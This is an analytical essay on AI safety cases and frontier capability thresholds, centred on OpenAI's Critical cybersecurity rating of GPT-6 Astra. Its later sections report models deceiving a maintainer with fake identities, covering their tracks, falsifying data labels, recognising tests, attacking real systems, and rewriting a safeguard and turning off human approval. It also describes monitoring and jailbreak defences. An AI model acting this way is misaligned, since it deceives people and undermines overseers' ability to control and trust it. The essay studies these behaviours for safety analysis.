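If a model could cause harm by working well, its developer can't show that it is safe just by showing that it rarely fails. The developer needs other arguments, and may have to change them as its models improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into four types and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). When deference is applied to AI, the expert who vouches for a system is another AI.

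An inability argument starts with a list of ways that people or models could cause a catastrophe. Testers then design safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't cause a catastrophe in those ways. To make sure that the model isn't hiding an ability, they train it on examples of people doing the tasks and test it again. If it still fails, the developer has good evidence that it can't cause the harm.

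An inability argument can fail if the testers overlook a plan for causing harm, or if someone later builds software around the model that makes it more capable. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which testers can measure by giving the model easier versions of each task. They rate inability arguments as strong and practical, but expect them to stop working as models improve. They reason that a model that could do half the cognitive work in a major economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

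That has partly happened for biological weapons. According to the paper, AI systems in March 2024 seemed incapable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer argue this about Mythos 5.1 for known biological weapons, so it relied on safeguards instead. It still argued that the model was incapable of causing a catastrophe with new kinds of weapon, so the safety argument for a single model can depend on the threat.

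In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model is able to cause the harm but argues that safeguards will prevent it. The developer may restrict what the model can reach or monitor what it does. Testers assume that the user, or the model itself, will try the best available way around these safeguards, and they check whether it works. The model's weights must also be secure for the argument to hold.

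Control becomes harder to rely on when people want a model to do more. Blocking an agent's access to outside websites prevents it from submitting a visa form, but also from booking a flight. A developer that gives an agent broad access has to argue that the agent will use it properly, which is a trustworthiness argument. The evidence for that argument comes from observing the model's behavior in a wide range of situations.

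Rare failures are a serious problem for such evidence. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in a million. Testers who try 100,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model, it will misbehave catastrophically about 100 times. Real users may also behave differently from testers, and together they put much more effort into finding jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues add that a model might behave well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, and they think ruling this out will probably require fundamental research advances.

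A developer who argues that a model is safe because it is trustworthy must again show that it is reliable. While a model lacks a dangerous ability, its mistakes can't lead to the catastrophe that ability would make possible. Once it has the ability and nothing outside the model prevents its use, safety depends on the model behaving as intended almost every time. The shift in concern from malfunction to competence therefore describes the middle of the progression better than the end.

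### Misalignment as a technical failure

A common objection to the claim that danger shifts from malfunction to competence is that a misaligned model has malfunctioned in the usual engineering sense, because it did something its developer did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups possible loss of control with reliability problems under the heading of malfunctions, according to a summary by IISD, a think tank. The legal blog Inside Privacy explains that heading as covering systems that fail or operate outside their intended parameters. On that definition, the claim applies only to misuse.

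Misalignment can be called a malfunction, but it differs from ordinary malfunctions in how it changes as models improve. A model that gets better at arithmetic makes fewer arithmetic errors, while a model with a wrong aim becomes more dangerous as it gets better at planning. It therefore matters in practice how often capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong aim and how often they fail at random.

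Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if its answer changes with each attempt. The researchers use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk.

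As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Random errors can become less common even as they make up a larger share of all errors. Suppose an older model has a total error of 0.40, half of it from variance (the random part), and a newer one has a total error of 0.10, 80% of it from variance. The error from variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08, but the error from bias has fallen faster, from 0.20 to 0.02. The study also used models from 2025 and mostly tasks with a known right answer, so its results can't rule out that a much stronger model would consistently pursue a wrong aim.

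The study does, however, undermine the idea that competence replaces malfunction as the source of harm. Running a model several times and combining its answers reduces random error, but an agent can't submit a form several times and average the results. People increasingly want agents to do long tasks with real consequences, and the study found that failures were least consistent on those tasks. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that more ability reduces many failures and makes some of the remaining ones more harmful.

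### Errors in the strongest models

Another objection is that the most capable models still make plenty of ordinary mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, ranks second on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model performance (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). On the firm's test of factual knowledge, it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

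The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly. At a rate of 59%, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines to answer about 16. A model can lower its rate by learning more or by guessing less, and one that guesses less hasn't always learned more. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

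Training can change the habit quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59% isn't strictly comparable with those figures, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy or were public and adding new ones.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents' capability and reliability improve at different speeds. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, and 24 months of releases had brought only small gains in reliability, which they measured separately from accuracy. One of their measures is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts at a task.

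Two agents can have the same 75% accuracy but very different consistency. If one always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, every *p* is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds three times out of four on every task, its consistency is 0.25. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't trust the second with anything important.

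Rabanser and colleagues list real incidents of this kind of failure. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An AI safety researcher might call both systems misaligned, which again shows that agents fit the division poorly.

These findings weaken premise 1. More capable models make fewer mistakes on average, but users often need to know when mistakes will happen, and progress on predicting them has been much slower. Developers that concentrate on dangerous capabilities still need to do conventional reliability work.

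### What the incident data show

If the claim is right, a falling share of harms should come from systems that don't work well enough, and a rising share from people using systems that do. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* gives some support for this. It uses language models to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, which collects submissions from experts and the public. In one version of the data, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and system failures for 22%. Among reports from 2025, the share from malicious actors was 57%.

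Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share that people caused intentionally rose every year.

But most of this deliberate harm has little to do with the catastrophes that motivate the capability thresholds. Of 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Few were cyberattacks, according to a more detailed view of the tracker. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. A convincing fake video call shows how a system can cause harm by working well, but such incidents may be rising more because the tools are cheap and widely available than because frontier systems have advanced.

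The data are also far from representative. According to a slide in a presentation hosted by NIST, the American standards agency, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Reporting is probably uneven too, since a deepfake of a politician is more likely to make the news than a wrong dose suggested in a private chat. This would make malfunctions look rarer than they are. Malfunctions can also become more numerous while their share of incidents falls, for example if they double while fraud triples.

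Classifying the incidents adds more uncertainty. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers read only ten incidents. Their agreement on how severe the harms were scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some language models matched or beat that score, which isn't high. The data are reasonable evidence that deliberate misuse makes up a growing share of reported incidents, but poor evidence about its share of all harm.

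### Harms outside the thresholds

The prevalence of fraud supports the objection that a focus on catastrophe can crowd out attention to harms that are already happening. None of the three developers has a capability threshold for fraud, biased hiring software or a chatbot's effect on a lonely user. TIME reported that human-computer interaction incidents, which include delusions linked to chatbots, rose in 2025 while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* rates one event at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

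The focus on a few leading companies may also leave gaps. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that also covers smaller and openly available models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer monitors how people use a model on their own machines, so incidents there may go unnoticed.

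This evidence shows that the thresholds leave out many harms, but not that they cause anyone to neglect them. A company can deal with fraud through its ordinary rules on misuse. The thresholds are more likely to draw attention away from other harms when a government or safety team has limited time and treats them as a complete list of what matters. The White House responded quickly to the visa forms, for example, by demanding that AI developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. The episode had done little damage, but it fitted an existing worry about frontier models.

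### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

Persuasion should be an easy example of harm from a capable model, because manipulating people well is itself a capability. Yet OpenAI and Google changed their policies on it in opposite directions within six months.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It said it would address persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. That September, Google announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025).

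The companies agree that AI can be used to manipulate people but differ over whether a capability threshold is the right way to address this risk. Persuasion does not fit OpenAI's criteria for a tracked danger well, because it often works slowly and a society can sometimes correct a false belief. Google's definition allows for harm that builds up over many exchanges with a model.

One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that its rules on campaigning apply to every model, however persuasive. A meaningful threshold for persuasion is also hard to set, because a chatbot's persuasiveness probably depends on the subject and the design of the conversation as well as the model. A laboratory score might therefore be a poor guide to an election. But rules of use don't require stronger safeguards when a new model turns out to be much more persuasive than the last. Google's threshold, which the company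 still calls exploratory, would require a safety case at that point. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

Google's threshold doesn't cover the delusion case because its definition concerns models that someone could misuse. A chatbot that agrees with a sick user for months may profoundly change that person's beliefs without anyone misusing it.

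## GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. The rating covers cybersecurity only. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology and chemistry, where it passed the company's warning marks on three of four tests, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, so the company had to choose them while developing Astra.

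### Four weeks from suspicion to release

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed a large improvement in programming and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High.

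OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. It paused only the internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

After another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then resumed smaller-scale work but delayed larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on 28 August, and was still holding back some small experimental runs when it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The threshold and the break-in both slowed the work that month, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused.

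### The definition and OpenAI's evidence

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks, or exploits, of every severity, all without human help. Hardened systems have extra defences. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal.

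OpenAI's most striking result was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build an exploit. OpenAI allows five attempts and checks for 16 signs of progress, up to running any code the attacker chooses on the target. A model that shows eight of the 16 scores 50% for that flaw, and one that runs such code in any attempt scores 100%.

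OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated, because Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and succeeded with that. Even an uninflated score would not have met the first condition, because the flaws were already known and the target was one component of a browser, without the full defences of the finished product.

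The company therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. These discoveries bear directly on the first condition, although they came from a test built around a single product.

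The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, standard research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety or to validate results, but not to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

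Astra took less than 12 hours to develop an attack on the operating system. The attack gives an ordinary user account full control of the machine, but an attacker would need some access first, so this is one stage of an intrusion. OpenAI has withheld the names of both products and the details of the attacks because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but without this information outsiders can't judge how well defended the targets were.

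These results fit most of the first condition. The flaws were new, the targets were real and hardened, and nobody guided the research. It is more debatable whether the targets amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI also tested the models on 22 software components inspired by its internal systems, nearly all of which had flaws unknown to their makers. Astra broke into ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. Either condition is enough for the rating, and OpenAI's plain-language summary follows the first closely and barely mentions the second.

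### What outside testers found

Before the release, a security company called Irregular tested Astra in environments isolated from the public internet. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, requires a model to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and in doing so found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system.

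Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI tested the model under different conditions, so these findings don't necessarily contradict its own. Its experts gave Astra web access and dozens of assistants, and the two groups may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI relied on its stronger evidence, although a developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited Irregular's result to argue that Astra was still only High.

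The best evidence on the second condition came three months later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's cyber team, reports that Zero Energy had been through a security design review and had no planted route in. In most such exercises, the designers leave a path for the attacker to find.

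The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a twelfth halted by an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to finish an easier exercise, set in a small, weakly defended network.

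The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out two other limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might notice an intrusion that lasts for hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. That run was cheap, though, at about $50 of computing.

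The table compares Astra with its predecessor on the tests that give a figure for both.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% | First, indirectly |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 components inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 10 | 1 | First |
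| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real products | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | First |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 at least once | 6 of 10 at least once | Second |
| Zero Energy | Break into a reviewed company network with no planted route | All 11 completed runs | None | Second |

Counting a task as solved after a single success overstates a model's reliability. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, so it failed about four attempts in ten. Those failures may not matter to an attacker who can retry easily without being noticed, but they would matter a good deal to one who gets a single chance at a guarded network. In Irregular's short tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded only 52% of the time.

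### The first pathway: misuse

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious person could use the model to attack hardened systems, or the model could take harmful action that nobody had authorised. The company's misuse scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also planned for users who split an attack into innocent-looking steps across several conversations or accounts.

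The first safeguard against misuse is training the model to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

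The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the test left out the other safeguards that surround the model in public use.

Those other safeguards work in layers. A fast classifier scans conversations for cybersecurity content and passes anything it flags to a second model, which reasons about the request and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI can also apply stricter refusals to suspicious accounts, or ban them.

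OpenAI searched for ways around the full set of safeguards, using an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of the effort alone. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and added defences against them. Four outside red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Much of the remaining protection comes from restricting access. Security professionals need a model that can show whether a flaw is exploitable, but attackers want the same ability. OpenAI therefore reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Both versions use the same underlying model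 and have the same Critical rating. Preventing misuse of the Daybreak Blue version therefore depends on how well OpenAI vets members and how well they protect their accounts, on which OpenAI requires them to turn on extra security.

### The second pathway: unauthorised action

Refusals and account bans don't help if the model itself starts an attack. This can happen inside the company before any customer uses the model, so OpenAI applied safeguards during development. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra's weights, restricted access to them, and isolated the systems where the model runs. Staff could use a new Astra model internally only after it passed a set of alignment tests, and their use was limited at first.

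OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new internal monitoring checks every token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Its compute overhead is roughly 20%, a substantial burden for a company short of computing power. OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

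A similar system covers Astra's customers. It can pause an agent that appears to be exceeding its instructions, and in some products the user then decides whether to let the agent continue. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from outside software, OpenAI can't link the separate steps of a task or stop it automatically.

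OpenAI treats monitoring as a second line of defence and relies mainly on the model behaving well. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the off-limits target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

The AI Security Institute also tested Astra for unauthorised attacks before its release, with much less reassuring results. It asked models only to complete a cyber evaluation, in a fully simulated scenario that put no real system at risk. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that the real target depends on. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran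 supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

Both tests ran without cyber safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain the difference. But OpenAI planted two particular targets inside the test system, while the institute's simulations let the model go after outside projects. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that a lack of failures in its tests did not show reliable behaviour in other settings. The institute's figures, published on 28 September, support that point. They also weaken the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, at least for the kind of behaviour that matters most in a model this good at hacking.

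### The decision to release

OpenAI published its Critical finding on 1 September and released the model two days later. In the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) objected that the company had released the model despite warning about it.

OpenAI responded that the rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, and that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its *Safety overview* (2026) cites Astra's stronger resistance to jailbreaks, its alignment results and the new monitoring, but admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI also argues that defenders should have such models so they can find flaws before attackers do. This argument is reasonable for vetted defenders but weaker for a general release, because the standard version refuses most of the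 work that would give defenders an advantage.

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even inside the company. OpenAI stopped work that didn't comply, encrypted the weights and limited access to the most dangerous abilities, which took time and computing power. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have led to some of these steps anyway, since OpenAI had begun tightening its controls before it suspected that Astra was Critical.

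OpenAI's rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards was milder in practice than it sounds. In early August, when the safeguards were incomplete, OpenAI had not confirmed the rating and paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had safeguards that it considered adequate. A company can avoid a full halt this way whenever it designs the safeguards while still assessing the model. That may be sensible, but it leaves very little time for anyone outside the company to examine the safeguards.

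OpenAI also made each of the main judgements itself. It wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and chose the safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommended whether to treat the safeguards as sufficient, and its leadership decided. The group worked from a fuller report on the safeguards than the public one, which leaves out some details that would help attackers.

OpenAI assessed Astra itself but didn't understate the model's abilities. OpenAI gave it the highest rating available, on evidence that an outside tester only partly matched. The judgement about safeguards is more open to doubt. Later tests by the AI Security Institute supported the capability finding, but no comparable test exists for whether the remaining risk is small enough, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure for what "sufficiently" means.

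### Classification of later models

On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model. It treated both as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, without the additional measures for Astra. A week later the company introduced dots, always-on personal agents that run on Astra despite its Critical rating.

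GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement.

The Sol line therefore moved from High to Critical in eight weeks. OpenAI has no cybersecurity threshold above Critical, so the rating can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra poses a greater hacking risk than the first model rated Critical. The success rates in Zero Energy can't show this either, because both models broke in during every run they completed.

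## The argument that capable models can manipulate their deployment context

OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on tests, and it relies on refusals, monitors and access limits to keep the model safe in use. The tests and safeguards both depend on the company controlling the setting in which the model runs. The second claim behind capability levels is that a highly capable model can change that setting, or adapt its behaviour to it, making the tests and safeguards less reliable.

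### Three kinds of manipulation

A model can manipulate its deployment context in three ways:

- It can influence people, by persuading or deceiving those who use it, oversee it or control something it needs.
- It can alter its technical surroundings, such as the software, accounts and permissions it works with.
- It can distort the evidence people use to judge it, by behaving differently in a test, misreporting its work or falsifying data.

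In a single test run in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model released the month before, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

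Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the model's persistence with a hard task, so manipulation in this sense doesn't require a human-like motive. Google's manipulation threshold covers a different case, in which a person misuses a model to sway other people.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers establish a model's capability level and its safeguards in a particular context.
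2. A capable model can recognise features of that context.
3. It has the means to act on the context.
4. It may be disposed to do so.

If all four are true, developers can't treat either the context or the test result as fixed.

Some kinds of manipulation depend on these premises more than others. A model can behave better during a test only if it recognises the test, but it can change a permission that blocks it without recognising anything unusual. A model can also do harm by misreading its context. In several incidents in 2026, models attacked real systems that their outputs described as simulated.

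### How far results depend on the context

A small change in a test's wording can greatly change its result. Before Astra's release, AISI gave the model simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

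OpenAI also tested models on difficult office tasks with and without a written policy on when an agent must ask for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate was low either way, at 3.4% and 3.0%.

A developer could reply that it tests capability under the most favourable conditions it can arrange, with filters off and good tools, so other contexts should only lower the result. That is a fair answer for capability, provided the model is trying, but a weaker one for propensity, because nobody knows in advance which conditions will bring out a model's worst behaviour. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos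 5 would behave in one.

### Recognising a test

Models now often remark in their written reasoning that someone may be testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

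OpenAI looked for evaluation awareness in more ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to various models, removed the final turn from each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated their tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%.

These remarks don't prove that a model can tell a test from real work, because models also make them during real work, at a rate of 0.76% in the original tasks. Suppose one task in 100 is a test, and a model mentions testing in half of the tests and in 0.76% of the real tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks, it would mention testing in 50 of the 100 tests and in about 75 of the 9,900 real tasks, so most of its remarks would be wrong.

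Awareness of being tested doesn't always explain good behaviour either. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the coding tasks. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned testing, Astra received about 57% fewer.

But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. AISI studied this in its October follow-up to the July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have suggested the idea in some of those cases.

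A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. Testers may underestimate the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it suspects a test of its conduct, or overestimate it if the model attacks targets more freely because it thinks they are simulated.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging would be the most damaging use of evaluation awareness for capability levels, because it could leave a model below a threshold it should have crossed. There is little evidence that models do this unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases. OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, including for sandbagging, though this finding comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection.

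Sandbagging is hard to rule out because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one. Success is much harder to fake, and Astra couldn't have built a working attack on a hardened browser without the ability to do so. Sandbagging therefore doesn't cast doubt on its Critical rating. It could affect Astra's rating below High in self-improvement, which depends on what the model failed to do. Low ratings need more evidence than high ones for this reason, although nothing suggests that Astra held back.

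Models have distorted other kinds of evidence without being told to avoid detection. Apollo gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them. It produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Astra's rate of 0.17% is low, but a company that relies on models for much of its safety research will have them label a lot of data.

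AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research inside a simulated company, without any prompt to do so. It found no cases.

### The means to act

Several incidents in 2026 showed that models can change things outside their assigned task. That summer, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each problem in the benchmark requires a model to attack an assigned target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The incident mainly involved the difficult problems. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

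In September Anthropic published an assessment of four of its own incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
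- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In AISI's July exercise, one agent also changed the conditions for others. It left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these, which broke testers' usual assumption that repeated runs are independent.

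The obvious objection is that people gave the models the access they used. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" in a test with the safety filters off. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

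This reply is right about the incidents, and it shows that ordinary security still helps a lot. But companies also deliberately give agents broad permissions, because agents can't do much useful work without them. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one in every 1,600 tasks. In one case, a user wanted an emergency change released quickly, and Astra rewrote a safeguard that would have blocked the release. In another, it set up an automated helper with far broader permissions than the job required and turned off human approval of each action. The users had asked for these outcomes, but not for Astra to loosen the controls.

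OpenAI also counts disabling a monitoring system as serious misbehaviour. If an agent did that and then denied it, the denial would be more worrying, because people can restore the monitor only after they find out it was switched off.

### The honeypot test

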